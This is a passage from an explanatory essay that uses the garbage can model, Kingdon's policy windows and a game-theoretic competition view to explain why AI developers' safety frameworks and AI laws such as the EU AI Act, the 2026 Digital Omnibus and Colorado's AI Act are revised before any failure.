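The company needs 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2 units to make the decision. The four managers supply 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 units a month, but at a solution coefficient of 0.6 only 1.32 units take effect, so the lease is still undecided after the first month. After the second month the total is 2.64, which exceeds 2.2, so the company signs the lease and settles both complaints. Cohen and colleagues call this "decision by resolution".

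Now suppose that after the first month the employees take both complaints to a new committee on working conditions. The lease then has no complaints attached to it, so it needs no energy, and the managers have already spent 1.32 units on it. The company signs in the second month, as before, but this time it is a decision by flight, which settles neither parking nor heating. A reader of the minutes would find two months of work and a discussion of both complaints before the decision, and could easily conclude that it dealt with them.

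In this version the employees move the complaints deliberately. The program moves a problem only when another choice is closer to completion, so with these numbers it would have left both complaints where they were. Flight is more likely when a choice has many problems attached to it and is far from completion.

The company could also sign the lease before anyone attached a problem to it, perhaps because employees were busy raising complaints about parking and heating during the annual budget. Cohen and colleagues call this decision by oversight, and it takes very little effort. In the printed code, a choice with no problems attached is made at once, even if nobody has worked on it.

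### How often decisions solved problems

Across all the runs, 40% of the simulated organisations' choices resolved at least one problem, and the other 60% were made by flight or oversight. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' figures for the percentage of choices that resolved problems, by load and access structure.

| Load | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialised access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
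| Light | 38 | 61 | 65 | 55 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 60 | 30 |
| Heavy | 35 | 23 | 50 | 36 |
| All | 26 | 37 | 58 | 40 |

If anything, the 40% is too high, because the paper counts a choice as resolution even when some of its problems leave and the organisation solves only the rest.

The paper reports flight and oversight only as a combined figure, but they can be separated for one of the three access structures. Under specialised access, each problem can attach to only one choice, so flight is impossible and the 42% of choices that resolved nothing must have been decisions by oversight. The figures for the other two structures can't be divided this way.

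On average, the simulated organisations made 9 of their 10 choices but left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. Decision-makers and problems tended to move together from choice to choice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people in such an organisation would feel they were always working on the same problems in slightly different settings, mostly without results.

Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. In the runs with a hierarchy, the organisations used flight or oversight, and so decided without solving a problem, for 86% of the important choices that arrived early and 54% of the unimportant ones. "Important" has a narrow meaning in the program, so this result may not apply to major policy decisions. Where access is hierarchical, the most important choice is the one that the fewest problems can reach, and it will often have none attached.

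Chance explains only part of the results. Under hierarchical access, the organisations solved 25% of the unimportant problems that arrived late, and between 44% and 48% of the rest. Being important or arriving early raised a problem's chance of being solved by about the same amount.

Cohen and colleagues also used the model to predict how universities would cope with falling budgets. For a large, rich university, the share of decisions that resolve problems drops from 68% to 21% when money first becomes tight and later recovers to 65%. They wrote that, if the model was right, magazines would soon credit some new president with bringing such a university peace and progress. In the simulation, the recovery comes from a lighter workload and a more equal division of energy between important and unimportant people, not from anyone's leadership. People at a developer who say its new framework reflects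 lessons learned can likewise be sincere but mistaken about what caused the change.

### Evidence from real people

In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) tested the model on people. They divided 64 participants in Denmark and Italy into groups of four. Each group faced 8 choices and 16 problems over 10 periods, and repeated the task ten times. In each period, participants saw on a screen how much effort each choice still needed, then decided where to put their own effort without knowing what the others were doing. The more problems a group solved, the more its members could expect to earn.

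The groups made 62% of their choices by flight or oversight, compared with 60% in a rebuilt version of the 1972 program with the same settings. They solved an average of 2.98 of 16 problems, compared with 2.64 in the program. They did not improve over the ten rounds, although choices and problems arrived in the same order every time. In later interviews, members of unsuccessful groups said they had confused one another by changing tactics. The lack of improvement is a problem for the planned learning view, because the groups had both repetition and quick feedback.

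The totals match closely, but people behaved differently from the program. In the program, everyone works on the choice closest to completion. People did this only 57% of the time, and 34% of the time they worked on the choice furthest from completion. Knudsen and colleagues then ran the program with decision-makers who chose at random. These solved 6.04 problems, about twice as many as the people did, and flight and oversight fell to 42% of choices. The finding that most decisions solve nothing therefore depends partly on everyone preferring the choice closest to completion, and not only on the structure.

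The experiment is also less like an organised anarchy than its name suggests. The participants worked in a fixed group with one clear goal, and they had read the rules. The computer moved the problems from choice to choice. The experiment therefore tests how people divide their effort and has little bearing on unclear preferences or fluid participation.

There is less evidence from workplaces. In *On the "yarisugoshi" phenomenon*, Takahashi (2023) recounts coining this Japanese term, which roughly means letting something go past, to ask employees about decision by flight in a questionnaire. Businesspeople at first denied that it happened, but the survey confirmed it, and he published the first results in 1992. This supports the claim that decision by flight occurs in ordinary companies, though a questionnaire only records what people say about their work and cannot trace a problem from one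 meeting to the next.

None of these studies examined an AI developer or a regulator. Using the model to explain safety policies therefore assumes that what holds for universities, laboratory groups and Japanese companies also holds for AI developers and regulators.

### A framework review as a garbage can

The model's three conditions seem to hold at least in part when an AI developer reviews its framework, though applying the model to such a review is an interpretation rather than a finding.

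Developers' preferences are unclear in the model's sense. Anthropic, for example, had not decided exactly what its research threshold should cover until staff raised the hard case that led to the July 2026 edit. Its technology, again in the model's sense, is also unclear, because nobody has good evidence on how a test score relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

Staff turnover and internal transfers make participation fluid. When Anthropic announced version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it also said that Jared Kaplan would replace Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Aleksander Madry led OpenAI's preparedness team when the company published its beta framework in December 2023, but OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024, nine months before version 2. In late 2026, Anthropic was moving employees to safety projects, and they had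 to leave other work. These moves changed who was available for a policy review, but they do not show that anyone's arrival or departure changed the text.

Choice opportunities are easy to find because developers and governments have scheduled them. Anthropic's regular risk reports and the yearly assessments in the European code are two examples, and a model launch is a third.

In an invented example of the garbage can model, a developer's framework is due for its annual review in March. A security engineer has had a draft scale of protection levels since the autumn, when she wrote it for a customer who then lost interest. A lawyer needs somewhere to put the reporting duties that a new statute imposes. A biologist believes that the threshold for biological weapons is too high, but he misses the meetings because his manager assigned him to a model launch in February. In April the company publishes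 a new version that adds the protection levels and a chapter on reporting but leaves the biological weapons threshold unchanged.

The company's security had not failed, and nobody had debated the matter with the biologist. If the review had been in December, the biologist would have attended, and the lawyer might not yet have had a statute to deal with. The company would probably write in its published changelog that it had strengthened its framework based on experience, and the people who wrote this could sincerely believe it.

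Suppose reviewers cannot agree on how to define a threshold, so they leave it for the next risk report and publish the rest of the new framework. In the garbage can model, this would be a decision by flight, because the company has made its decision and the unresolved disagreement has moved to the risk report. It would be a decision by oversight if the company published a new version because the date had arrived, before anyone had raised a problem.

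The threshold for harmful manipulation that Google DeepMind added in September 2025 is a plausible example of the garbage can view. No known accident prompted the change, and the company already had its research on manipulation and a habit of regular revision. On this view, the research was already finished, and the next revision was an opportunity to use it. But the company may have begun the research because its staff were worried about manipulation. In that case the problem came first, and the revision is better evidence for planned learning.

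Anthropic's October 2024 revision fits the garbage can model poorly, because the shortfalls the company listed clearly came before the remedies. Version 2.2 of its policy also left approval of changes to the board, which resembles the model's hierarchical decision structure. More people may come and go, however, while staff write the draft.

### The dispute over the theory and the program

Almost thirty years after the model appeared, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) published the most thorough attack on it, *Recycling the Garbage Can*. They argued that the verbal theory was not an adequate foundation for scientific progress. They also reran the original program and found that its decision-makers move in lockstep, whereas the theory describes shifting combinations of people and problems. They concluded that the theory and the simulation are incompatible, that later work built on both had made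 many of the original faults worse, and that the theory needed a fundamental overhaul.

The lockstep follows from the model's rules. Each decision-maker works on the open choice closest to completion, so when everyone may take part in every choice (the unsegmented structure), they all see much the same list and pick the same choice. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator*, rebuilt the program independently and also found that decision-makers, and occasionally problems, moved together under this structure.

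The program also involves very little chance. Once the orders in which choices and problems arrive are fixed, each run has only one possible outcome. The paper uses two orders for choices and two for problems, so its 324 runs compare 81 kinds of organisation under four patterns of timing, which is a small basis for a theory in which timing matters so much.

Olsen objected in the same year that the critics' plan to rescue the garbage can ideas was alien to the spirit of the work. He thought they relied on a narrow notion of what makes political science valuable, which cut them off from questions that had occupied the field for centuries. He was interested in the limits of explaining politics as the rational pursuit of goals, and in the alternatives. Healy (2010), in *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page*, reproduces a passage that makes a related defence. According to the passage, people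 cited the 1972 paper for its imagery and paid little attention to the simulation, and the critics attacked the simulation because they could not effectively attack the imagery.

Both replies partly explain why scholars valued the paper. But a theory reduced to a metaphor cannot explain why a particular company changed a particular rule. The 1972 paper also presented the simulation as a translation of its ideas and drew conclusions about universities from it, so it was fair for critics to check whether the simulation matched those ideas.

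Later reconstructions supported part of the model. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *The garbage can model of organizational choice*, rebuilt it so that each member of the organisation acts separately. They concluded that some of the original results might come from particular programming choices, but that the basic insights held under a wide range of conditions. A version in the Computational Model Library, *The Garbage Can Model*, also lets members pass difficult problems to colleagues. Most decisions in it still solve no problem, and members keep facing the same problems.

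The claim that many decisions solve nothing is therefore fairly well supported, although the random decision-makers in Knudsen and colleagues' study limit how far it holds. The original program offers much less support for the more interesting claim that chance meetings determine what an organisation decides.

Another objection is that the theory is hard to refute. In *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Mucciaroni argues that John Kingdon's adaptation of it to government policy is too broad and ambiguous to be falsifiable as a whole. He also quotes Bendor and colleagues' complaint that many applications "do little more than describe some parts of an organization as garbage cans". The same complaint could be made about the invented framework review above, because almost any meeting has people, problems and proposals in it, and an observer can always say that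 they happened to come together there.

Part of the trouble is that later studies rarely referred to the model's original simulation, although its code was in print, as Inamizu (2015) notes in *Mysteries in the Original Simulation Model*. Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, call the model "often invoked but rarely studied". They rebuilt it so that the program randomly matches problems, people and solutions waiting in queues. This gives chance the role it had always had in the verbal theory.

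Mucciaroni adds that Kingdon's version explains when an agenda changes better than how or why, because it concentrates on temporary circumstances and neglects lasting ones such as institutions and culture. This also seriously limits its use in explaining safety policies. The garbage can model might explain why a clause on manipulation appeared in September rather than March, but it is much less able to explain why so many developers organise their frameworks around capability thresholds, a pattern that must have a more lasting cause than who attended a particular meeting.

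### What the view forbids

The garbage can model explains something only if some possible facts would count against it. Bendor and Shotts (2012), in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, show that the model can be made precise enough to meet this condition. They built versions that include chance. Behaviour in these versions can be chaotic over short periods, but the patterns of choice are systematic and testable. The patterns depend on how much members' preferences conflict, how members divide their attention and how often they make mistakes.

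For safety policies, the clearest test of the garbage can view is whether proposals existed before the problems they supposedly solve. The view is right about a developer only if someone wrote at least some of the policy's clauses earlier, for another purpose, and attached them to a new problem when a review came up. It would be wrong about a developer whose files showed that staff had recorded every problem before writing the change that answered it. Dated drafts would settle the matter, but developers do not usually publish them.

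The garbage can view is also incompatible with a revision whose content would have been the same regardless of when the review took place or who attended. If a developer postponed its review by three months, replaced half the reviewers and still made the same changes for the same reasons, timing and attendance did not matter. Two developers that face the same new evidence but hold their reviews in different months come close to a natural experiment on timing, provided neither copies the other.

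Dates alone are weaker evidence. The garbage can view predicts that revisions will come at reviews, launches and other occasions for making decisions, but so does planned learning, whose defenders want developers to schedule reviews. If a developer made an unscheduled revision soon after a test result, and aimed it at the fault the result exposed, that would be evidence for planned learning. A pattern of such revisions across several developers would be hard to reconcile with the garbage can view.

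The garbage can view would also be weakened if revisions consistently went in one direction. Chance meetings should tighten some rules and loosen others, depending on who was there and which problems and solutions they brought. If nearly all developers loosened the same kind of commitment within a few months of one another, something other than chance must have been pushing them. Chance meetings would produce a consistent direction at a company whose staff all want the same thing, but the model doesn't cover companies with such clear preferences.

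The simulation suggests that narrow revisions are more likely to resolve problems than complete rewrites. Its organisations resolved problems in 58% of their choices when each choice was open to only two problems, and in 26% when any problem could attach to any choice. Anthropic's July 2026 edit concerned one question about one threshold, and the company answered it. The February 2026 rewrite covered the whole policy and was open to far more problems. If rewrites of that size settled the questions raised in them as reliably as narrow edits do, the simulation would be a poor guide to how developers revise their policies.

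## The policy window view: how governments change AI rules before any disaster

On the policy window view, a government changes its rules when officials are paying attention to a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and politicians have a reason to act. These conditions rarely coincide for long. A disaster can bring them together, but so can an election, a product launch or an approaching deadline. A government may therefore rewrite its AI rules before they have failed, or even before they have applied to anyone.

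The political scientist John Kingdon set out this view in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on his study of health and transport policy in the US federal government. Scholars now call it the multiple streams framework. It adapts the garbage can model to governments but gives chance a smaller role.

### What Kingdon changed in the garbage can model

Kingdon kept the claim that problems and solutions arise separately, but he sorted the model's four flows into three streams. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention. Few get it, and attention soon moves on. A problem can gain attention before anything has gone wrong. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, note that attention may turn to a problem after a dramatic event, but also because people sense that a well-developed solution already exists.

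The policy stream holds the proposals. *Garbage Can*, a set of University of Utah course notes, quotes Kingdon's description of a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. He called this the "policy primeval soup", after the mixture in which life began, because ideas collide and combine, and many fade. Those that survive tend to be technically feasible, acceptable to the specialists and not too expensive. Others can take years to accept a proposal, a process Kingdon called "softening up".

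The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from interest groups and parties, and policymakers' own beliefs. A change of government often gives policymakers the motive and the opportunity to act.

A policy window is a short period in which people can join the three streams, a step Kingdon called coupling. Policy entrepreneurs do most of this work. They spend time and money promoting a proposal and connect it to whatever problem has attention. Suppose an official has worked for six years on a plan to inspect private ferries. A new transport minister wants an early success, and a newspaper has just run a series on crowded boats. The official presents the plan as the answer to crowding, and the minister adopts it even though no ferry has sunk. If the minister had arrived a year later, the newspaper might have been writing about trains instead. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers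 waiting for a big wave, because they can prepare for a window but usually cannot create one.

Kingdon's theory drops the separate flows that the 1972 garbage can model gave to participants and choice opportunities. People take part in all three of Kingdon's streams, and windows roughly replace choice opportunities. More importantly, specialists in the policy stream discard most proposals before a government acts, so chance influences when it acts more than what it adopts. Kingdon's theory is therefore more likely than the garbage can model to explain the content of a rule.

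Kingdon built the theory to explain which issues reach the agenda, and many bills that reach it still fail. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe how scholars later extended it to decisions, implementation and the ending of policies. Anyone who uses it to explain why a legislature passed an AI law is relying on those extensions.

### Focusing events and punctuated equilibrium

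Thomas Birkland gives disasters a much larger part in policy change. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise, and the groups often try to widen or contain the issue. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original notion of a focusing event was too broad, and discusses a narrower one limited to sudden, unpredictable events that overwhelm everything else on the agenda. For AI, his theory predicts that attention to new rules will surge after an accident or attack, and that industry and its critics will then fight over what the event meant. His theory cannot explain why a rule changes without such an event, but such a change doesn't refute it, since Birkland never claimed that only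 disasters change policy.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a government can deal with only a few issues at once, so specialists manage most policies quietly and change them little. When an issue does reach the top of government, policy can change quickly and a lot. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Cairney and Jones explain that, unlike in Kingdon's account, a radical proposal may not need years of softening up if its supporters can find an institution less committed to the existing policy. The theory predicts many small changes and a few very large ones, with the large ones following a surge of attention, whether or not anything has failed. AI laws are a poor test of the theory so far, because few have existed long enough to have had a stable period.

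### The EU AI Act and ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. The Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023) explains that systems for hiring or for deciding welfare benefits faced strict duties, while chatbots faced only light transparency rules. The draft did not address general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify because the same model can draft a letter, write software or screen job applicants.

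OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention to the problem. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. The release was sudden and widely known, but no disaster had occurred, so it would not count as a focusing event under a definition built around disasters.

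Proposals to cover general-purpose AI predated ChatGPT. Slovenia circulated one in November 2021 while chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The Council adopted a position covering such systems on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT's release, so its 27 governments must have begun negotiating the text before then. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had also pressed for such rules. Parliament's negotiators then supported them and added duties for the developers of the underlying models. As Kingdon would expect, a solution was already in circulation when the problem became urgent.

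ChatGPT's release created a policy window partly because Parliament was still deliberating. The Berkman Klein Center calls the release a "timely opportunity" for this reason. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, legislators would have had to reopen a finished law, which is much harder than amending a draft.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU's AI Act should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. They worried that binding duties would hold back European developers, and proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct instead. Under the compromise negotiators reached in December, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

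In Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk reads this history as successful adaptation, because the institutions revised the text during negotiations and set up bodies that could refine it later. He rejects the claim that ChatGPT simply exposed an obsolete law. His reading is close to the planned learning view, which is compatible with the policy window view here. Legislators learned that general-purpose models mattered, and they could act on it quickly because a draft was open and others had already written proposals. But they revised a bill, not a rule in force, so the case is weaker evidence of how governments revise rules they have already adopted.

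### The 2026 Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the EU's already adopted law by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide.

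The duties had not yet applied to anyone, so they could not have failed. In the regulation's preamble, Parliament and the Council gave administrative reasons for the delay. The technical standards on how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems before sale. This made compliance more of a burden than legislators had expected, and they thought keeping the old date would raise costs without justification.

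Businesses had been asking for such a proposal before the Commission published the Omnibus in November 2025. That July, more than 40 European executives, including those of ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The politics had already shifted in February at an AI summit in Paris, where Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU needed to cut red tape and announced €200 billion of investment in AI, according to the think tank ORF (2025). European Digital Rights and other civil-society groups opposed the wider package of digital changes, which included the Omnibus, as a rollback of people's rights.

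The deadline helped to open the policy window and would soon have closed it. The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days earlier, and its preamble describes the entry into force as a matter of urgency.

Planned learning is also a plausible explanation here, because the preamble states that experience with the parts of the law already in force can inform the parts still to come. It explains the choice of dates less well. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission had wanted the duties to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available, subject to final deadlines. Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates. A government concerned only with the missing standards would probably have preferred the Commission's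 version. Fixed dates give companies certainty, which is a good reason to choose them, but if the standards are late again, the EU will need another law to postpone the duties, and therefore another policy window.

The regulation also changed a duty that already applied, although the online guide states that nothing in force was rolled back. Since February 2025, companies had been required to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level. The European Union explained that a strict duty did not suit every company and especially burdened small ones.

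Another part of the same regulation was a response to harm. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators cited the widespread use of such systems and the damage to victims. The ban became law in the same vote as the postponement, which was not prompted by evidence of harm. Once a policy window is open for one change, supporters of another can use it, so looking for a single cause of the whole regulation would be a mistake.

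### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado revised its AI law twice before the law applied to anyone. The 2024 act covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers of these systems and the companies that use them to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people because of a trait such as race or disability. These harms are not the catastrophes that developers' frameworks cover, but the revisions raise the same question of why rules change before any failure has been observed.

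Governor Jared Polis signed the act with doubts and called for changes before it took effect, according to National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed. In a special session later that year, legislators agreed only to delay it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* gives the original start date as February 2026 and the new one as 30 June 2026.

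Critics saw the law itself as the problem. Colorado Politics' *Updated AI regulation bill clears Colorado House and Senate* (2026) reports that they called it burdensome and impractical. Legislators also worried that regulation was driving businesses away. Palantir, a large data company, had announced in February that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. One company's move is weak evidence about a law that had not taken effect, but it could still influence nervous legislators. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and those concerned about costs.

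Pressure from outside the state grew in the spring of 2026. The White House had already criticised the act as "burdensome" in an executive order. Alston & Bird (2026) report that in April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the US Department of Justice asked to join the case. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until he had finished writing detailed rules or the legislature had changed the law. The lawsuit fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, since xAI took its complaint to an institution with no attachment to Colorado's policy. In the end, the legislature settled the matter rather than the court.

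The replacement bill came out of months of task force meetings. According to the official record in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced it on 1 May, the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May, and the House passed it by 57 to 6 on 9 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to take effect. This quick passage followed two years of argument, a sequence that fits Kingdon's distinction between slow softening and sudden adoption.

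Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the new act removes the duty to take care to avoid discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from broad governance and impact assessments to rights for individuals. Companies must tell people when AI plays a material part in an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the AI's role, and the person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the outcome.

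The sponsors presented the bill as a consensus. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had also led the earlier effort, called the 2024 act "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026) summarises the announcement in which Polis's office said the new law would help "keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship". Supporters of the 2024 act had insisted that it protected people from discrimination, and Jennifer Bacon, a sponsor of the new bill, acknowledged that some people on both sides wanted it to go further.

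The 2024 act will therefore never take effect. Its replacement is law and imposes duties from 1 January 2027. The attorney general has until then to adopt rules on what companies must disclose after an unfavourable decision. The lawsuit may not be over, because Colorado Politics reports that xAI agreed to file its injunction request within 28 days after the state finalises its rules, whether they implement the old law or the new one.

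### The revoked executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national security, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. It also gave federal agencies many tasks. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

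President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden orders. He did not cite an accident or any harm the AI order had failed to prevent. Three days later he issued a second order, in which he described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to write an action plan within 180 days.

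The Republican Party proposed repealing Biden's AI order in its July 2024 platform, which called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation. Republicans in Congress had also objected to using the Defense Production Act to regulate AI. Supporters of the order answered that without mandatory reports, the government would depend on what companies chose to tell it about dangerous models. The policy window for repeal opened at the inauguration, a date known before the order was issued.

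Kingdon's streams are easy to find here, but they add little to the simpler account that a candidate promised to revoke an order, won, and revoked it. No one had to build support for a replacement policy, because there wasn't one on the first day. Cairney and Jones point to a better match in the work of Peter Hall, another political scientist, who described rare and dramatic changes in which new people replace the existing policymakers and so don't need to persuade them. Trump did not reverse everything at once. Biden had issued an order on energy and land for AI data centres six days before Trump took office, and Trump kept it until July 2025, when he revoked it in an order to speed up data centre permits.

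A president can revoke an executive order without anyone else's agreement, so a window to revoke one can stay open for four years. Kingdon's theory is more useful when many people have to agree and the chance to act may not come again.

### Published studies of AI policy

Few published studies apply multiple streams to AI, and the clearest example concerns strategies rather than laws. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) compares the national AI strategies of the Gulf monarchies, combining multiple streams with a second framework on how far governments involve other groups. It finds that the problem and policy streams converge in Saudi Arabia and align in Oman, while Bahrain's policy stream is still at an early stage.

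This is a reasonable way to describe the strategies, but it hardly tests the theory. A government publishing a strategy will naturally present its problems and solutions as matching. To find out whether they arose separately, a researcher would need to know who proposed what, and when, before the strategy appeared.

*Post-GPT Policy*, by Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, comes closer to measuring one of Kingdon's streams, though it does not study his theory. It uses computer analysis of language and close reading to trace how EU policy documents and media articles discussed the risks of AI around ChatGPT's release and the introduction of the AI Act. A dated record like this could show when officials began to treat general-purpose models as a problem, which matters greatly to the argument about the AI Act.

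Researchers apply Kingdon's theory widely, so neglect of it doesn't explain the shortage of AI studies. DeLeo and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed articles in English from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the main chapters on his framework. Of the 3,459 articles they found, 334 stated in their abstracts that they applied the framework. Health accounted for 27% of those and governance for 25%, while technology was not among the six most common subjects. The count also stops in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

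### Whether a window is visible only afterwards

Mucciaroni objects that Kingdon's theory is too broad to refute, and this applies especially to policy windows. "Policy window" may be just a name for the weeks before a law changed, since every new law has a problem that somebody mentioned, a text that somebody wrote and politicians who voted for it.

Much of the research is open to this criticism. Cairney and Jones reviewed 41 studies, most of them from a list compiled by a leading scholar of the framework, and found that few engaged seriously with wider policy theory and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's own concepts. They think this is partly because the theory is easy to use. A researcher can read a couple of chapters and write a publishable case study without a codebook or a hypothesis to test. An earlier review, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, found that scholars used the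 same terms without shared definitions. DeLeo and colleagues report that an international network of researchers has responded by agreeing on shared hypotheses and starting to test them.

Many policy windows for AI rules open on dates known in advance. In 2024, the EU's high-risk duties were already due to start in August 2026, and a new US president was due to take office in January 2025. Researchers can therefore list such opportunities first and then check what governments did with them, including when they did nothing.

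Colorado offers a small test of this kind. In 2025 the governor had doubts about the act, industry was complaining and the start date was close, but legislators managed only to postpone it. A year later they replaced it by large majorities. Complaints and a deadline therefore do not seem to have been enough. The most obvious thing missing in 2025 was a text that both camps could accept, and Kingdon's theory predicts failure when no acceptable proposal is ready. But the lawsuit and the Justice Department's intervention were also new in 2026, so the comparison cannot show which of the three made the difference.

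The EU's next deadline is 2 December 2027. If the standards are late again and European leaders still want to cut red tape, the theory predicts another postponement in the months before then, since the proposal needs only a new date. If the duties start on time under those conditions, the theory will have failed a fair test. If legislators postpone the duties even though the standards are ready, the missing standards were probably never the main reason for the delay.

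Kingdon's theory explains much less about the direction of change than about its timing. A policy window can lead to a stricter rule as easily as a weaker one, and the duties for general-purpose models were stricter. But between January 2025 and July 2026, Washington, Denver and Brussels all withdrew, narrowed or postponed major AI rules, and their windows opened for different reasons. These are only three cases, and they are not independent, because the federal government put pressure on Colorado. Even so, leaders in all three places said they were acting to protect innovation, and in Denver and Brussels they also talked about attracting or keeping business. Kingdon's theory does not explain why they had the same worry at the same time.

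## The view that competition drives revision

Leaders in Washington, Denver and Brussels may have worried about innovation at the same time because they were competing for the same companies and investment. AI developers also compete with one another. On the competition view, a developer loosens a safety rule when following it puts the developer at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, and tightens a rule when safety attracts customers or staff. Neither change requires an accident, since a rival's launch can suddenly increase the disadvantage of following a rule that has worked perfectly.

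The view can hold even if developers are neither greedy nor careless. A safeguard takes up staff time, delays launches and blocks some harmless requests. These burdens fall on the developer that adopts it, while everyone, including rivals, benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, a company with weaker safeguards may build the dangerous model anyway. Even a developer that cared only about safety could therefore decide that a rule only it followed was doing more harm than good.

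### A race and a coordination problem

Suppose developers A and B both test every model for two extra months before launch, and each must decide whether to keep or loosen this safeguard. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A and then for B, counting both profit and safety.

| Choices | Race | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A loosens, B keeps | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
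| A keeps, B loosens | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Both loosen | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the race, if B keeps the safeguard, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by loosening it, because it then launches first. If B loosens the safeguard, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by loosening it. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by loosening, and the same is true for B. So both loosen the safeguard and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

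The coordination problem changes one payoff. A developer that loosens alone now gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers stop trusting it. If B keeps the safeguard, A does better by keeping it too (3 rather than 2). If B loosens, A still does better by loosening (2 rather than 1). It is now stable for both developers to keep the safeguard, but it is still stable for both to loosen, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will keep the safeguard with probability p, A can expect 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from keeping and 2 from loosening, so A does better by keeping it if p is more than one half.

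The two situations need different remedies. In a race, A gains by loosening its safeguard even if B keeps its own, so proof that B is keeping it does not help. The remedy has to change the payoffs, for example through a law that fines whoever loosens. In a coordination problem, good evidence that B is keeping its safeguard is enough for A to keep its own. That evidence becomes harder to get as the number of rivals grows. If A has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of keeping the safeguard, the chance that all four keep it is only 41% (0.8⁴).

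Keeping safeguards can also be stable in a race if the developers compete repeatedly. Suppose B would respond to any loosening by A by permanently loosening its own safeguard. If A loosened, it would gain 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and lose 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). A will keep its safeguard if it cares enough about the later rounds, but a developer that expects the next model to settle the contest has little reason to keep its own.

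### Marginal risk clauses

Some safety frameworks state what the developer may do if a rival is less careful. These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025 refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

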